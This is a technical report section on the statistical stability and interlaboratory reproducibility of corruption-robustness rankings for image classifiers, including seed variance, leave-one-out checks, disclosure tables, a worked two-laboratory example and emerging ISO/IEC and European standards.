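Suppose two models, A and B, each score about 50% on the same 1,000 photos. Only A is right on 40 of them and only B on 60, so B leads by 2 points, with a standard error of 1.0 point. If the models had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 photos, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and a 2-point lead would be very weak evidence that B is better.

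The same reasoning applies to fog at level 3, where Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network classified 52 more of the 50,000 JPEG images correctly than the ordinary one did. The paper doesn't report on how many images exactly one of the two networks was right. If it was a tenth of them, the standard error of the difference would be about 71 images, and another sample of photos could easily put the ordinary network ahead.

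### Training runs that differ only in their seed

The third kind of chance comes from the models themselves, so more test photos can't reduce it. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with the same procedure and different seeds. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, and trained it further on ImageNet in 30 separate runs. They tested all 80 networks on ImageNet-C at severity level 5. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

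| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |

Between ResNet-50 runs that differ only in their seed, clean accuracy hardly varies, but accuracy on heavily pixelated images varies more than 20 times as much. If the runs follow a normal distribution, two chosen at random will differ by 2.7 points on average under pixelation. The larger network's accuracy varies less than ResNet-50's under pixelation but more under contrast. Its runs also used three different ways of setting the starting weights of the final training stage, which may explain part of its variation.

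Many different networks fit the training data and do equally well on clean test images, and chance decides which of them a training run produces. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. These networks can perform differently on corrupted images.

They also found that a run's accuracy on one corruption correlated only weakly with its accuracy on clean images or on other corruptions, and the 95% intervals for these correlations all included zero. A run that scored above average under pixelation therefore did not reliably do so under contrast, so some of this variation should cancel out in an average over many corruptions. If the four corruptions in the table were uncorrelated, the ResNet-50 average over them would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

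The average can still vary a good deal between runs. *Suppress and Diversify*, a recent paper, reports eight training runs of a ResNet-18 with its own method. Clean accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 68.5% (standard deviation 0.14 points), while accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6% (standard deviation 1.0 points). The paper describes the variance as minimal and notes that every run beat the network trained without the method, which scored 32.9%. But the 3.4-point range is wider than the 1.9-point gain that the paper reports for this network in another comparison, and the 32.9% is a single figure with no results from repeated seeds. The method probably helps a ResNet-18, but one run isn't enough to tell by how much.

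The same paper compares six versions of one step in the method and reports a single score for each. Five score between 35.3% and 35.6% on ImageNet-C. The paper adopts the 35.6% version as its default, but a different seed could have put any of the five first.

Some of these differences between runs are lasting properties of the trained networks. *Suppress and Diversify* retested the eight runs on corrupted versions of the ImageNet-V2 photographs, and they ranked in the same order, apart from one tie. The lowest and highest runs on ImageNet-C have the same clean accuracy, 68.5%, so clean accuracy could not have predicted their order. On clean images, the differences look more like luck with the particular test photos. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites work by Jordan (2023) in which runs that did better on one clean test set did no better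 on a second, with a correlation of 0.03.

D'Amour and colleagues support the distinction with a permutation test, which compares the spread of the networks' accuracies with the spread expected if their errors were distributed among them at random. The spread of the 50 ResNet-50 networks' clean accuracies is compatible with random errors (p = 0.203). Their accuracies on ObjectNet, a set of photos of objects in unusual positions and settings, vary more than random errors would explain (p = 0.002). The paper doesn't report this test for ImageNet-C.

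The size of the seed effect depends heavily on what the tester measures. *On the Extreme Variance* examines certified robustness, the share of images for which a proof guarantees that no small change can alter the model's answer. Over ten seeds, it found a standard deviation of 28.8 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst runs. None of the corruption results vary this much, so a tester can't use a figure for seed variation from another kind of robustness.

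### Ranking trained models and ranking training methods

How much the training seed matters depends on what the ranking is for. Someone choosing between trained models to deploy can ignore it, because the weights are fixed and any advantage from a lucky seed will remain. A researcher who wants to know whether AugMix is a better training method than ANT has to account for the seed, because anyone who adopts the method will train with a different one.

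If accuracy has a standard deviation of s between runs and the researcher trains each method k times, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is s√(2/k). If s is 1.0 point, as in *Suppress and Diversify*, one run of each method gives a standard error of 1.4 points, and the researcher needs eight runs of each for a 1-point difference to equal two standard errors. For ResNet-50 under heavy pixelation, where s is 2.4 points, the researcher would need about 46 runs of each.

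Three runs, a common number, leave a lot of uncertainty. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares three versions of a method on ImageNet-R, a set of artworks and other depictions of objects, using three training seeds for each. Their average accuracies are 85.27%, 85.17% and 85.13%. With runs paired by seed, the 95% interval for the difference between the first two extends from −0.62 to +0.82 points. The interval is so wide partly because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. With three runs, the interval extends 2.5 estimated standard deviations either way, compared with 0.7 for ten. The paper rightly says that it has not shown the versions to be equally good, because a real difference of half a point could go undetected.

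Expense is a fair objection to repeated training, especially for large models. A researcher who can afford only one run per method can still publish the result as a ranking of the trained models, without claiming that it shows which method is better.

### Leaving out one corruption at a time

Leaving chance aside, a simple test of how much a ranking depends on any one corruption is to delete each in turn and rank the models again. The CIFAR-10-C results of Ford and colleagues are a useful example because two networks are nearly tied. The network trained on light noise averages 81.18% over 15 corruptions, and the adversarially trained network averages 80.96%. (Both averages are recalculated from the results for each corruption. The paper prints the second as 80.9.) The 15 corruptions include speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost.

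The table gives the noise-trained network's accuracy minus the adversarially trained network's, in percentage points.

| Corruption left out | Difference on that corruption | Average difference on the other 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | +12.7 | −0.67 |
| Speckle noise | +9.3 | −0.43 |
| Shot noise | +9.0 | −0.41 |
| Snow | +4.7 | −0.10 |
| Brightness | +4.7 | −0.10 |
| JPEG compression | +4.6 | −0.09 |
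| Pixelation | +3.7 | −0.03 |
| Elastic stretching | +0.4 | +0.21 |
| Frosted-glass blur | −0.6 | +0.28 |
| Fog | −1.2 | +0.32 |
| Defocus blur | −3.5 | +0.49 |
| Zoom blur | −5.6 | +0.64 |
| Gaussian blur | −7.9 | +0.80 |
| Motion blur | −8.9 | +0.87 |
| Contrast | −18.1 | +1.53 |

Deleting a single corruption puts the adversarially trained network ahead in seven of the 15 cases. The noise-trained network leads by an average of 0.22 points, or 3.3 points summed over the 15 corruptions, so deleting any corruption on which it leads by more than 3.3 points reverses the order. The reversal from deleting pixelation is close to the smallest that results rounded to 0.1 can show.

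A larger lead can be reversed just as easily. In the same results, the ordinary network averages 76.3% and a network trained on stronger noise averages 74.7%. Without contrast, the ordinary network averages 75.2% and the other 77.1%. Removing fog instead also reverses the order. No single deletion moves either of these two networks above the noise-trained or the adversarially trained one, so those remain the top two, though their order is unreliable.

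Deleting one corruption is a weak test of a ranking's stability when the list contains similar corruptions. Deleting impulse noise, for example, leaves two other noises. Deleting a whole group changes the results more. The adversarially trained network leads by 2.3 points when the three noises are removed, and the noise-trained network leads by 3.0 when the five blurs are removed.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked 55 language models by their average score on every possible selection of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first at least once. The top three and the top five varied much more, with almost 60 different orders among the 70 selections.

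That second figure overstates the instability, because even a swap between fourth and fifth place counts as a new order. Halving a benchmark is also a drastic change, and many of the 55 models were variants of one design. But the method is easy to apply to corruption tests. Anyone can use published error tables to rank the models under all 6,435 ways of choosing eight corruptions out of 15.

### Splitting the variation by cause

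Variance decomposition estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each cause, which a tester can use to decide whether to spend money on more photos, more corruptions or more training runs. Deletions show that a ranking is unstable, but a tester can't use them to make that decision.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied it to tests of AI agents. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. The main data covered 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks, with 29,923 attempts at tasks. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, the study defines reliability as

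V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t × s)]

Here t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. V(model) is the variance between models in their average performance over all the tasks and scaffolds the test could have used. V(model × task) is the variance from some models being better suited to some tasks, and V(model × scaffold) is the same for scaffolds. V(rest) covers everything else, including luck in a single attempt. Reliability is 1 when only lasting differences between models affect the ranking. A task that is equally hard for every model doesn't enter the formula, because it doesn't change the models' order.

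Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms in the denominator but leaves the third unchanged. Hardy and colleagues estimated that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of website use, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

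Reliability also depended on what was being ranked. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models alone. These estimates are rough because each benchmark included only two or three scaffolds. When a scaffold suits one model particularly well, a buyer of that combination benefits, but the effect is a source of error in a comparison of models. Similarly, in corruption tests, the effect of the training seed is part of a trained network's performance but a source of error in a comparison of training methods.

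In a corruption test, corruptions correspond to scaffolds and photos to tasks. Ford and colleagues' table allows a simple estimate of the sampling error from each. The 15 differences between the noise-trained and the adversarially trained network, one per corruption, have a standard deviation of 8.1 points. If the 15 corruptions were a random sample of all the corruptions that matter, the average difference would have a standard error of 8.1/√15, or 2.1 points, nearly ten times one network's average lead over the other. Sampling photos adds much less error. Even if the difference between the two networks' shares of correctly classified copies had a standard deviation of 30 points across photos, sampling 10,000 photos would contribute a standard error of only 0.3 points. More photos would therefore do little to help a tester rank these networks, but better information about which corruptions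 the camera will encounter would help a lot.

The 2.1-point figure is only a rough guide, because the 15 corruptions are not a random sample and related ones tend to favour the same network. It also leaves out variation between training seeds, since the table has a single run of each network.

### A procedure for testing stability

A tester can combine these checks into one routine:

1. For each setting in the test, list the choices that a competent colleague could defend, with a reason for each. For example, there might be two lists of corruptions, two ways of weighting them (mean error and mCE), two severity ranges (levels 1 to 5 and 1 to 4) and two storage formats (in memory and on disk), which gives 16 versions of the test.
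2. Name one version as the main one.
3. Run every model on all the images that the 16 versions need, and keep the result for each image. In this example, only the storage format requires a second run. The other versions are new weights on the same results.
4. Rank the models under each version.
5. Within each version, draw photos at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, and rank the models again. Repeat this about 1,000 times. All the corrupted copies of a photo, and all the models' results on them, must stay together, so that the resampling respects the shared photos.
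6. For a ranking of training methods, resample the training runs as well.
7. Report Kendall's tau between the main ranking and each of the others, the best and worst rank of each model, and how often each pair of models reverses.

Step 7 should report reversals across versions separately from reversals across resamples. If two models swap places in 4 of the 16 versions, that 25% is a share of the listed choices, not a probability, because nobody drew the choices at random. If they swap places in 25% of the resamples, the lead is small compared with the variation due to which photos were in the test. Testing on more photos can resolve reversals across resamples, but resolving reversals across versions requires an argument about which version fits the use.

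Each model's range of ranks is often the most useful result for a buyer, since tau alone doesn't show which models changed places. In the leave-one-out example, the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks both range from first to second, so the buyer could choose between them on price or speed, or look up their results on the corruptions that matter most at the site.

### Fixing the versions beforehand

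A developer could run all 16 versions of the test and publish only a version in which its own model wins. Of the 15 single deletions above, the noise-trained network wins in eight and the adversarially trained network in seven, and supporters of either could give a respectable reason for the version they picked. Dehghani and colleagues describe the same danger, which they call "rigging the lottery", in fields without an agreed benchmark, such as recommender systems, where researchers can fit the tasks and the experimental set-up to their model.

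The usual reply is to choose the versions, and which one is the main one, before anyone sees the results, and then to report them all, so that any favourable version appears next to the unfavourable ones. Testing a single version offers no better protection, because readers can't tell how many others the developer tried first.

A set of versions can favour one model even if it is fixed in advance. A developer who already knows that its model copes well with noise can propose a set in which every version contains four noises, so that its lead looks stable. Padding the set with versions that nobody would use makes a sound ranking look unstable, which benefits the developer of the second-placed model. Someone with no model in the comparison should therefore choose the set. If the tester publishes the result for each image along with the ranking, others can add a version that was left out, as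 long as it only requires weighting the published results differently.

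## What two assessments must fix and disclose to be comparable

A laboratory can show that its own ranking is stable and still get a different ranking from another laboratory that tested the same models. Metrologists, who study measurement, distinguish repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test with the same set-up, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories run the test with their own staff, software and equipment. Machine-learning researchers often call a result reproducible if rerunning the original code gives the same number, which is closer to repeatability in the metrological sense.

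A corruption test on saved images has almost perfect repeatability, because the same model gives nearly the same answers to the same files every time. That tells us nothing about its reproducibility. If s_r is the standard deviation between repeats in one laboratory, and s_L is the standard deviation between the long-run averages of different laboratories, then single results from different laboratories have a standard deviation of

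s_R = √(s_r² + s_L²)

About 95% of the time, two results for the same model should differ by less than 2.8 × s_r if they come from one laboratory, and by less than 2.8 × s_R if they come from different laboratories. If s_r is 0.1 points and s_L is 0.5 points, these limits are 0.3 and 1.4 points. A buyer who looked only at the 0.3-point repeatability limit would mistake a 1-point difference between two laboratories' reports for a real difference between models.

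### Reproducing a score, comparing scores and agreeing on an order

How much two laboratories must have in common depends on what they want to agree on. We can split the score that laboratory l gives to model f into four parts:

score(f, l) = T(f) + L(l) + I(f, l) + e

T(f) is model f's average score over all laboratories that follow the method. L(l) is how much laboratory l's set-up raises or lowers every model's score, I(f, l) is the extra effect of that set-up on model f, and e is random error.

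- To reproduce a score, the second laboratory has to get the first one's number for the same model. L and I must be the same in both laboratories and e must be close to zero, so everything in the test has to match.
- To compare scores when one laboratory tested model X and the other tested model Y, L has to match, or at least differ by much less than the gap between the models. Differences in I can also distort the comparison.
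- To agree on an order, both laboratories test all the models. L then cancels out, because within each laboratory it is the same for every model. Only I and chance can make the two orders differ.

Dakkak, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?*, measured how preprocessing mistakes affect accuracy. They ran six public classifiers correctly, then with the red and blue channels swapped, and then without cropping. The table gives the percentage of undamaged ImageNet photos each model labelled correctly.

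| Model | Correct set-up | Red and blue swapped | No cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 78.4 | 67.4 | 78.3 |
| ResNet-50, version 1 | 77.4 | 63.2 | 75.9 |
| ResNet-50, version 2 | 77.2 | 63.4 | 75.7 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 60.4 | 72.7 |
| MobileNet | 73.3 | 59.2 | 71.3 |
| VGG-16 | 73.2 | 59.2 | 71.7 |

Swapping the colours makes every model 11 to 14 points worse, and most of the damage is in L. Only the two versions of ResNet-50 change places, so Kendall's tau is 0.87. Two laboratories could therefore almost agree on the order even if one had made this serious mistake. But if the laboratory that swapped the colours had tested only Inception-v3 and the other only VGG-16, a reader comparing their reports would put VGG-16 ahead by 5.8 points, when it is really 5.2 points behind.

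Omitting the crop has a smaller effect, but the effect varies more across models. Inception-v3 loses 0.1 points and MobileNet loses 2.0, which puts MobileNet behind VGG-16. These results come from clean photos, so they don't show how large L and I are under corruption.

### What to fix and what to disclose

Both laboratories must use the same value for a fixed item, but each may use its own value for a disclosed item as long as it reports that value. To reproduce a score exactly, the laboratories need to fix every item in this table. The second column lists what they need to compare scores or agree on a ranking.

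| Item | Fix or disclose | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption list and parameters | Fix | The laboratories measure different abilities under one benchmark name |
| Severity grid | Fix, and disclose the measured distortion at each level | Models whose error curves cross can swap places |
| Weights and baseline errors | Disclose, with the full error table | Two mCE figures can be on different scales |
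| Source images | Fix | Easier or harder photos shift the errors, and nobody can match results photo by photo |
| Saved files with checksums, or code with its version | Fix | One dataset name can cover different images |
| Encoder settings | Fix, if either laboratory saves its own lossy files | Compression can cost a noise-trained model far more than other models |
| Decoder | Disclose, and match the colour order to the model's training | Pixels differ slightly, or badly if the colours are swapped |
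| Resize filter | Fix for each model | Noise and fine detail reach the model at different strengths |
| Order of steps | Fix | Noise added before shrinking is weaker than its level suggests |
| Input size | Disclose for each model, and fix the size at which corruption takes place | A blur of a given pixel width covers less of a larger image |
| Seeds | Disclose | Nobody can regenerate the same images |
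| Model checkpoint (the file of trained weights) | Fix for any model that both laboratories test | Two training runs of one method can differ by several points |
| Training augmentations | Disclose | Readers can't tell whether training resembled the test |

When the laboratories test on tens of thousands of photos, they need only disclose their random seeds, because new random draws usually change a score by a fraction of a point. With a few hundred photos, they should use the same saved images. Training augmentations are part of the model, so a tester can't standardize them. If the developer won't reveal them, the report should record them as unknown.

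Authors tend to disclose a setting if getting it wrong stops the program from running. Li, Dakkak and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking*, observe that authors usually report a model's input size, because the model gives an error message if the size is wrong. Many don't describe their resize method, although changing it can change the predictions. The paper calls the result a "silent error", because the test runs normally but some of the answers are wrong.

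Stating the software version doesn't always identify how images were decoded. The same paper reports that TensorFlow's default method for decoding JPEG files varies between systems, so one script can produce different pixels on two machines. It also reports that Pillow and OpenCV use slightly different constants to convert colours. To calculate a pixel's red value, for example, Pillow multiplies one colour channel by 1.402 and OpenCV by 1.403. This changes the red value by at most 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 255, or one step after rounding, so disclosing the decoder is usually enough.

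The table omits hardware because it usually has little effect on accuracy, but a report should still state the hardware and the precision of the model's arithmetic. Dakkak and colleagues point out that a container, which packages a program with the software it needs, doesn't fix the hardware settings.

Their solution is a manifest, a short text file that a program reads to set up the test. It lists the software, model file, colour order, crop, resize method and normalisation values, and the program carries out the steps in the order listed. The manifest for Inception-v3 gives the resize method only as "bilinear", which Pillow and OpenCV implement differently. This works as long as everyone runs the manifest on the same platform. Two laboratories using their own software would also have to name the library and its version.

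### Checking two laboratories with a public model

Even complete reports can contain mistakes, so two laboratories should also compare results on a model that both can download. The check has five steps:

1. Both laboratories download the same checkpoint and compare checksums.
2. Each runs the model through its whole test, including the undamaged photos, and keeps the result for every image.
3. They compare the clean errors.
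4. They compare the two error tables cell by cell and flag any difference larger than a tolerance.
5. They trace each flagged difference to its cause.

If both laboratories use the same saved files, the tolerance should be close to zero, since only rounding can change an answer. If they use the same photos but make their own random draws, some answers will change by chance. The formula for comparing two models on the same photos also works for one model in two laboratories. If 10% of answers change, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference between the two error rates is 0.14 percentage points for 50,000 photos. If the laboratories drew separate samples of 50,000 photos, it would be 0.32 points for a model with an error rate of 50%. Matching results photo by photo requires an identifier for each photo, such as the original file name, which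 TensorFlow's *imagenet2012_corrupted* dataset keeps with every image.

ImageNet-C has 75 cells, so a tolerance of two standard errors would flag three or four of them by chance. A tolerance of 3.4 standard errors, or 0.5 points in the same-photo example, keeps the risk of any false alarm in the table to about 5%. Six of the 15 corruptions involve no random draws, so their 30 cells should match almost exactly. The laboratories should also check the average difference across the table, because a small bias in one direction can stay within the tolerance in every cell.

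The pattern of the differences helps to locate the cause:

- If the clean errors differ, the cause also affects undamaged photos. It could be the checkpoint, the colour order, the crop or the resize filter.
- If the clean errors agree but nearly all the corrupted cells differ, the laboratories may have stored the corrupted images differently.
- If the noises and blurs differ but brightness agrees, one laboratory may have resized the images after corrupting them.
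- If one corruption differs at every level, its code or parameters are the likely cause.

The second laboratory can then run the model on the first laboratory's image files. If the gap closes, the laboratories made the images differently; if not, they loaded the images or ran the model differently. Comparing the pixel values of one photo after every step will show where the two programs first differ.

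The ImageNet-C leaderboard contains a discrepancy that such a check could have explained. Hendrycks and Dietterich list an mCE of 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 74.3 for one trained with Patch Uniform, an augmentation method by Lopes and colleagues. The improvement is 2.4 points over that ordinary ResNet-50, but 6.3 points over Lopes and colleagues' own, which has an mCE of 80.6 according to a note below the table.

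The note doesn't explain the 3.9-point difference between the two ordinary networks, which could come from training, the test or both. If both groups had tested the same checkpoint, they could have ruled out training. The difference is large enough to matter to the ranking, since it exceeds six of the nine gaps between neighbouring entries on the leaderboard.

A successful check on one model doesn't guarantee agreement on others, because it measures L plus the value of I for only that model. In Ford and colleagues' tests under Gaussian noise, for example, switching to the published JPEG files lowered the ordinary network's accuracy slightly but the noise-trained network's accuracy a great deal. Laboratories should therefore use at least two public models, one with ordinary training and one trained on noise, and add others that resemble the models they plan to rank.

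### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, Laboratory 1 tests model P and reports a mean error of 47.0%, while Laboratory 2 tests model Q and reports 38.0%. Both used the same 10,000 photos and applied Gaussian noise, defocus blur and brightness at five levels, with the parameters from the ImageNet-C code. A buyer comparing the reports would conclude that Q is better by 9 percentage points.

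The laboratories then run a public model. Its clean error is 24.0% in both. The table shows its other errors, in per cent.

| Corruption and laboratory | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, laboratory 1 | 40.0 | 51.0 | 66.0 | 82.0 | 94.0 |
| Gaussian noise, laboratory 2 | 29.0 | 34.0 | 43.0 | 53.5 | 68.0 |
| Defocus blur, laboratory 1 | 42.0 | 49.0 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 82.0 |
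| Defocus blur, laboratory 2 | 32.0 | 35.0 | 42.3 | 49.2 | 56.0 |
| Brightness, laboratory 1 | 26.0 | 28.0 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| Brightness, laboratory 2 | 26.1 | 28.0 | 31.0 | 34.9 | 40.1 |

If a tenth of the answers under noise change between sets of random draws, the standard error is 0.32 points. With 15 cells, a tolerance of 2.9 standard errors, or 0.9 points, keeps the risk of any false alarm at about 5%. All five noise cells differ by at least 11 points. Defocus blur involves no random draws, so its cells should match almost exactly, but they differ by at least 10 points. The brightness cells differ by at most 0.1 points, or ten photos, which small differences in decoding could explain.

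The matching clean errors suggest that both laboratories loaded the right model and prepared undamaged photos in the same way. Laboratory 2's blur errors at levels 3 and 4 are almost the same as laboratory 1's at levels 1 and 2. In the ImageNet-C code, the blur radius is 3 and 4 pixels at levels 1 and 2, and 6 and 8 pixels at levels 3 and 4, so laboratory 2's blur seems to be half as wide as it should be. Laboratory 2's noise also looks about half as strong, since its error at level 5 is close to laboratory 1's at level 3. Laboratory 2 turned out to have corrupted photos at twice the model's input size and then shrunk them, while laboratory 1 shrank them first.

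The public model's error, averaged over the 15 cells, is 53.5% in laboratory 1 and 40.1% in laboratory 2, which shows that the two tests differ. P is 6.5 points better than the public model in laboratory 1, and Q is 2.1 points better in laboratory 2, which suggests that P leads Q by 4.4 points. This assumes that stronger noise and blur would raise Q's error by exactly as much as the public model's. To get the right gap, laboratory 2 has to correct the order of steps and test Q again. Q's mean error is then 49.0%, so P leads by only 2.0 points.

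### What an error table can and can't repair

If the laboratories had differed only in the weights they used to calculate their scores, anyone with both full error tables could have recalculated the scores with the same weights, without rerunning any tests. A difference in weights is therefore the least serious disagreement between two laboratories, provided that both publish their full error tables.

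Reweighting can only combine errors that someone has measured. In the worked example, laboratory 2 never tested Q with a blur radius above 5 pixels, so reweighting its results cannot show how Q performs at the radii of 6, 8 and 10 pixels that laboratory 1 used. A reader also cannot calculate a model's accuracy on JPEG files from its accuracy on uncompressed images, because compression affects some models far more than others.

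When differences in code change only the strength of the damage, some results can still be compared. A reader could compare laboratory 2's blur at levels 3 and 4 with laboratory 1's at levels 1 and 2, though this would cover only two of the five blur levels. To find such matches without knowing why the results differ, the reader needs the measured distortion at each level. Becker and colleagues provide tools to calculate it in their open-source library, imdeg.

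### What the standards ask for

Standards could save laboratories from negotiating each item. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a joint series on the robustness of neural networks, numbered 24029. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that gives background on existing methods. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods, which prove properties of a network mathematically.

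Part 3, on statistical methods, is the closest to corruption testing. The draft by ISO/IEC (2025) is dated 8 December 2025 and marked as subject to change. It was still a draft on 2 February 2026, when BSI, the UK's standards body, published an identical text for comment as *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026).

In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The draft of Part 3 says that an organisation

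- should describe the type, variability and intensity of the perturbations, with a justification
- shall set a threshold before the assessment and justify it
- shall document and justify its choice of datasets
- shall describe any tool, algorithm or automated process that selects, generates or transforms the data
- shall test each perturbation separately where possible, and also test meaningful combinations

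These rules cover the corruption list, the severity grid and the source images fairly well, but the draft doesn't mention seeds, software versions, image encoding or resizing. A strict assessor could treat the resizing code as a tool that transforms the data, but an organisation might also meet the requirement by naming a library without its version. The omission is understandable in a document that also covers speech, text and sensor readings, but without these details it is difficult to reproduce the original evaluation in a later one, as the draft requires.

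The missing details could change a verdict. Under one method in the draft, a system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold. In the worked example, the public model's error rises by 29.5 points in laboratory 1 and by 16.1 points in laboratory 2. With a threshold of 20 points, the model fails in laboratory 1 and passes in laboratory 2, even though both laboratories could describe their perturbations in identical words.

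Requiring tests of combined corruptions also makes their order more important, since adding noise to an image and then blurring it gives a different result from blurring it first. Becker and colleagues, who mainly test one corruption at a time, note that a test protocol can record the operations and their order when these are known.

According to its abstract, IEEE standard 3129-2023, which IEEE lists as active, sets out test specifications and indicators for evaluating image recognition services under common corruptions and adversarial attacks (IEEE, 2023). The abstract doesn't specify which parameters or test conditions a report has to include.

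In Europe, the robustness standard is at an earlier stage. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards supporting the EU's AI Act, and its *General FAQ* lists robustness among the subjects. Companies that follow a harmonised standard can be presumed to comply with the law. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the work.

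The plan has changed since then. In *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), a notice from Serbia's standards body, ISS, Part 2 of a planned series on trustworthy AI was to cover accuracy and robustness. The comment period closed on 6 January 2026. By July, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, showed Part 2 as transparency and had no part on robustness. The project page for *AI trustworthiness framework*, from Germany's standards body, DIN, now lists robustness as Part 5, with a start date of 4 August 2026. The page has no draft text, so it doesn't yet give laboratories any reporting requirements. The Luxembourg list also includes prEN 18281, a draft standard on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems, which may cover some of the same preprocessing.

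Standards bodies in other fields often test a method with an interlaboratory comparison, in which many laboratories apply it to the same samples. For corruption tests, the samples would be a set of public models, and the results would give estimates of s_r and s_L. Dakkak and colleagues made a similar comparison on a small scale, between their own measurements of the six classifiers and the accuracies that the models' owners had reported. Five matched to within 0.04 points, and Inception-v3 differed by 0.36 points. Close agreement is therefore possible on clean photos, where testing involves fewer steps to get wrong than a corruption test does.

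### Fixed tests and undisclosed corruptions

Specifying a test more exactly makes it easier for developers to tune their models to it. A developer who knows all 15 corruptions and their parameters can train on them or on very similar alterations. The scores would still be reproducible, but they would be a weaker measure of how the model handles damage it hasn't seen. Mintun and colleagues showed with a new list of corruptions that this can happen even when developers follow the rules.

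Testers can combine a fixed, public core of corruptions with a secret set. Anyone can reproduce the results on the core. An organiser with no model in the comparison chooses the secret corruptions and runs every model on them. Before the first test, the organiser publishes a checksum of the corruption code and parameters. After the last test, it releases both so that anyone can confirm that the corruptions didn't change. The next round uses new secret corruptions.

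The two results should be reported separately. Suppose model M beats an ordinary reference model by 12 points on the core and 3 on the undisclosed corruptions, while model N beats it by 9 and 8. Averaging the two sets would put N slightly ahead but hide that M's advantage is mostly limited to the core. M's developer may have tuned it to the test, or the undisclosed corruptions may involve a kind of damage that N handles better. In either case, N's larger lead on the undisclosed corruptions gives a buyer who can't predict the model's operating conditions a reason to prefer it.

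While the corruptions remain secret, another laboratory can't check the results, so a mistake like the one in the worked example could go unnoticed. Laboratories with different secret sets also can't compare their scores on them. The organiser can reduce both problems by sharing the set in confidence with a second laboratory and running the public-model check there.

A secret test also becomes less reliable as more submissions are scored on it. If chance gives each submission's score a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of 100 equally good submissions will look about 0.75 points better than it is. The organiser can limit the number of submissions and publish only each model's average, not its full error table, until the round is over. The full table should be published for the core, because readers need it for reweighting.

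The core matters more than the undisclosed corruptions to a regulator or a buyer with a contract to enforce, because a disputed result has to hold up in a second test. The undisclosed corruptions are most useful on a public leaderboard, where developers submit repeatedly and have a strong incentive to tune their models to the benchmark.

### The cost of disclosure

Most items in the table take little effort to record because the tester's own program already contains them. Dakkak and colleagues asked model developers they worked with to prepare manifests, and the developers usually took less than ten minutes to prepare one and deploy the model. Those developers knew their models well and used a ready-made platform, so a laboratory reconstructing the settings of someone else's model should expect to take longer. That is still little work compared with testing a model on 3.75 million images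 and finding out later that the colours were swapped.

Dakkak and colleagues are less optimistic about checklists that authors fill in voluntarily. People won't use a checklist that is too demanding, and the quality of their answers will vary if too much is left to their discretion. Putting the settings in a file that the test program reads avoids part of this problem, because the program can stop if one is missing. Laboratories could also have the program record software versions and checksums automatically.

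Saved images take more storage and bandwidth to share than code does, but laboratories that use the published ImageNet-C files, as Hendrycks and Dietterich recommend, only have to name the files and confirm their checksums. A laboratory that makes its own images can publish the code, the seeds, a checksum for each file and a few hundred sample images that others can use to test their copy of the code.

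Disclosure is hardest for commercial models, because a company may refuse to publish its checkpoint or describe its training data. It can still publish a checksum of the checkpoint, which reveals nothing about the weights but lets a customer confirm that the delivered model is the one the laboratory tested. With an online service, the laboratory can't inspect the weights or the preprocessing, and the provider may change either without notice. The laboratory can record the test dates and the service's stated version, and send the same few hundred images at the start and end of the test. If the answers change by more than the service's normal variation, the scores may come from two different models.
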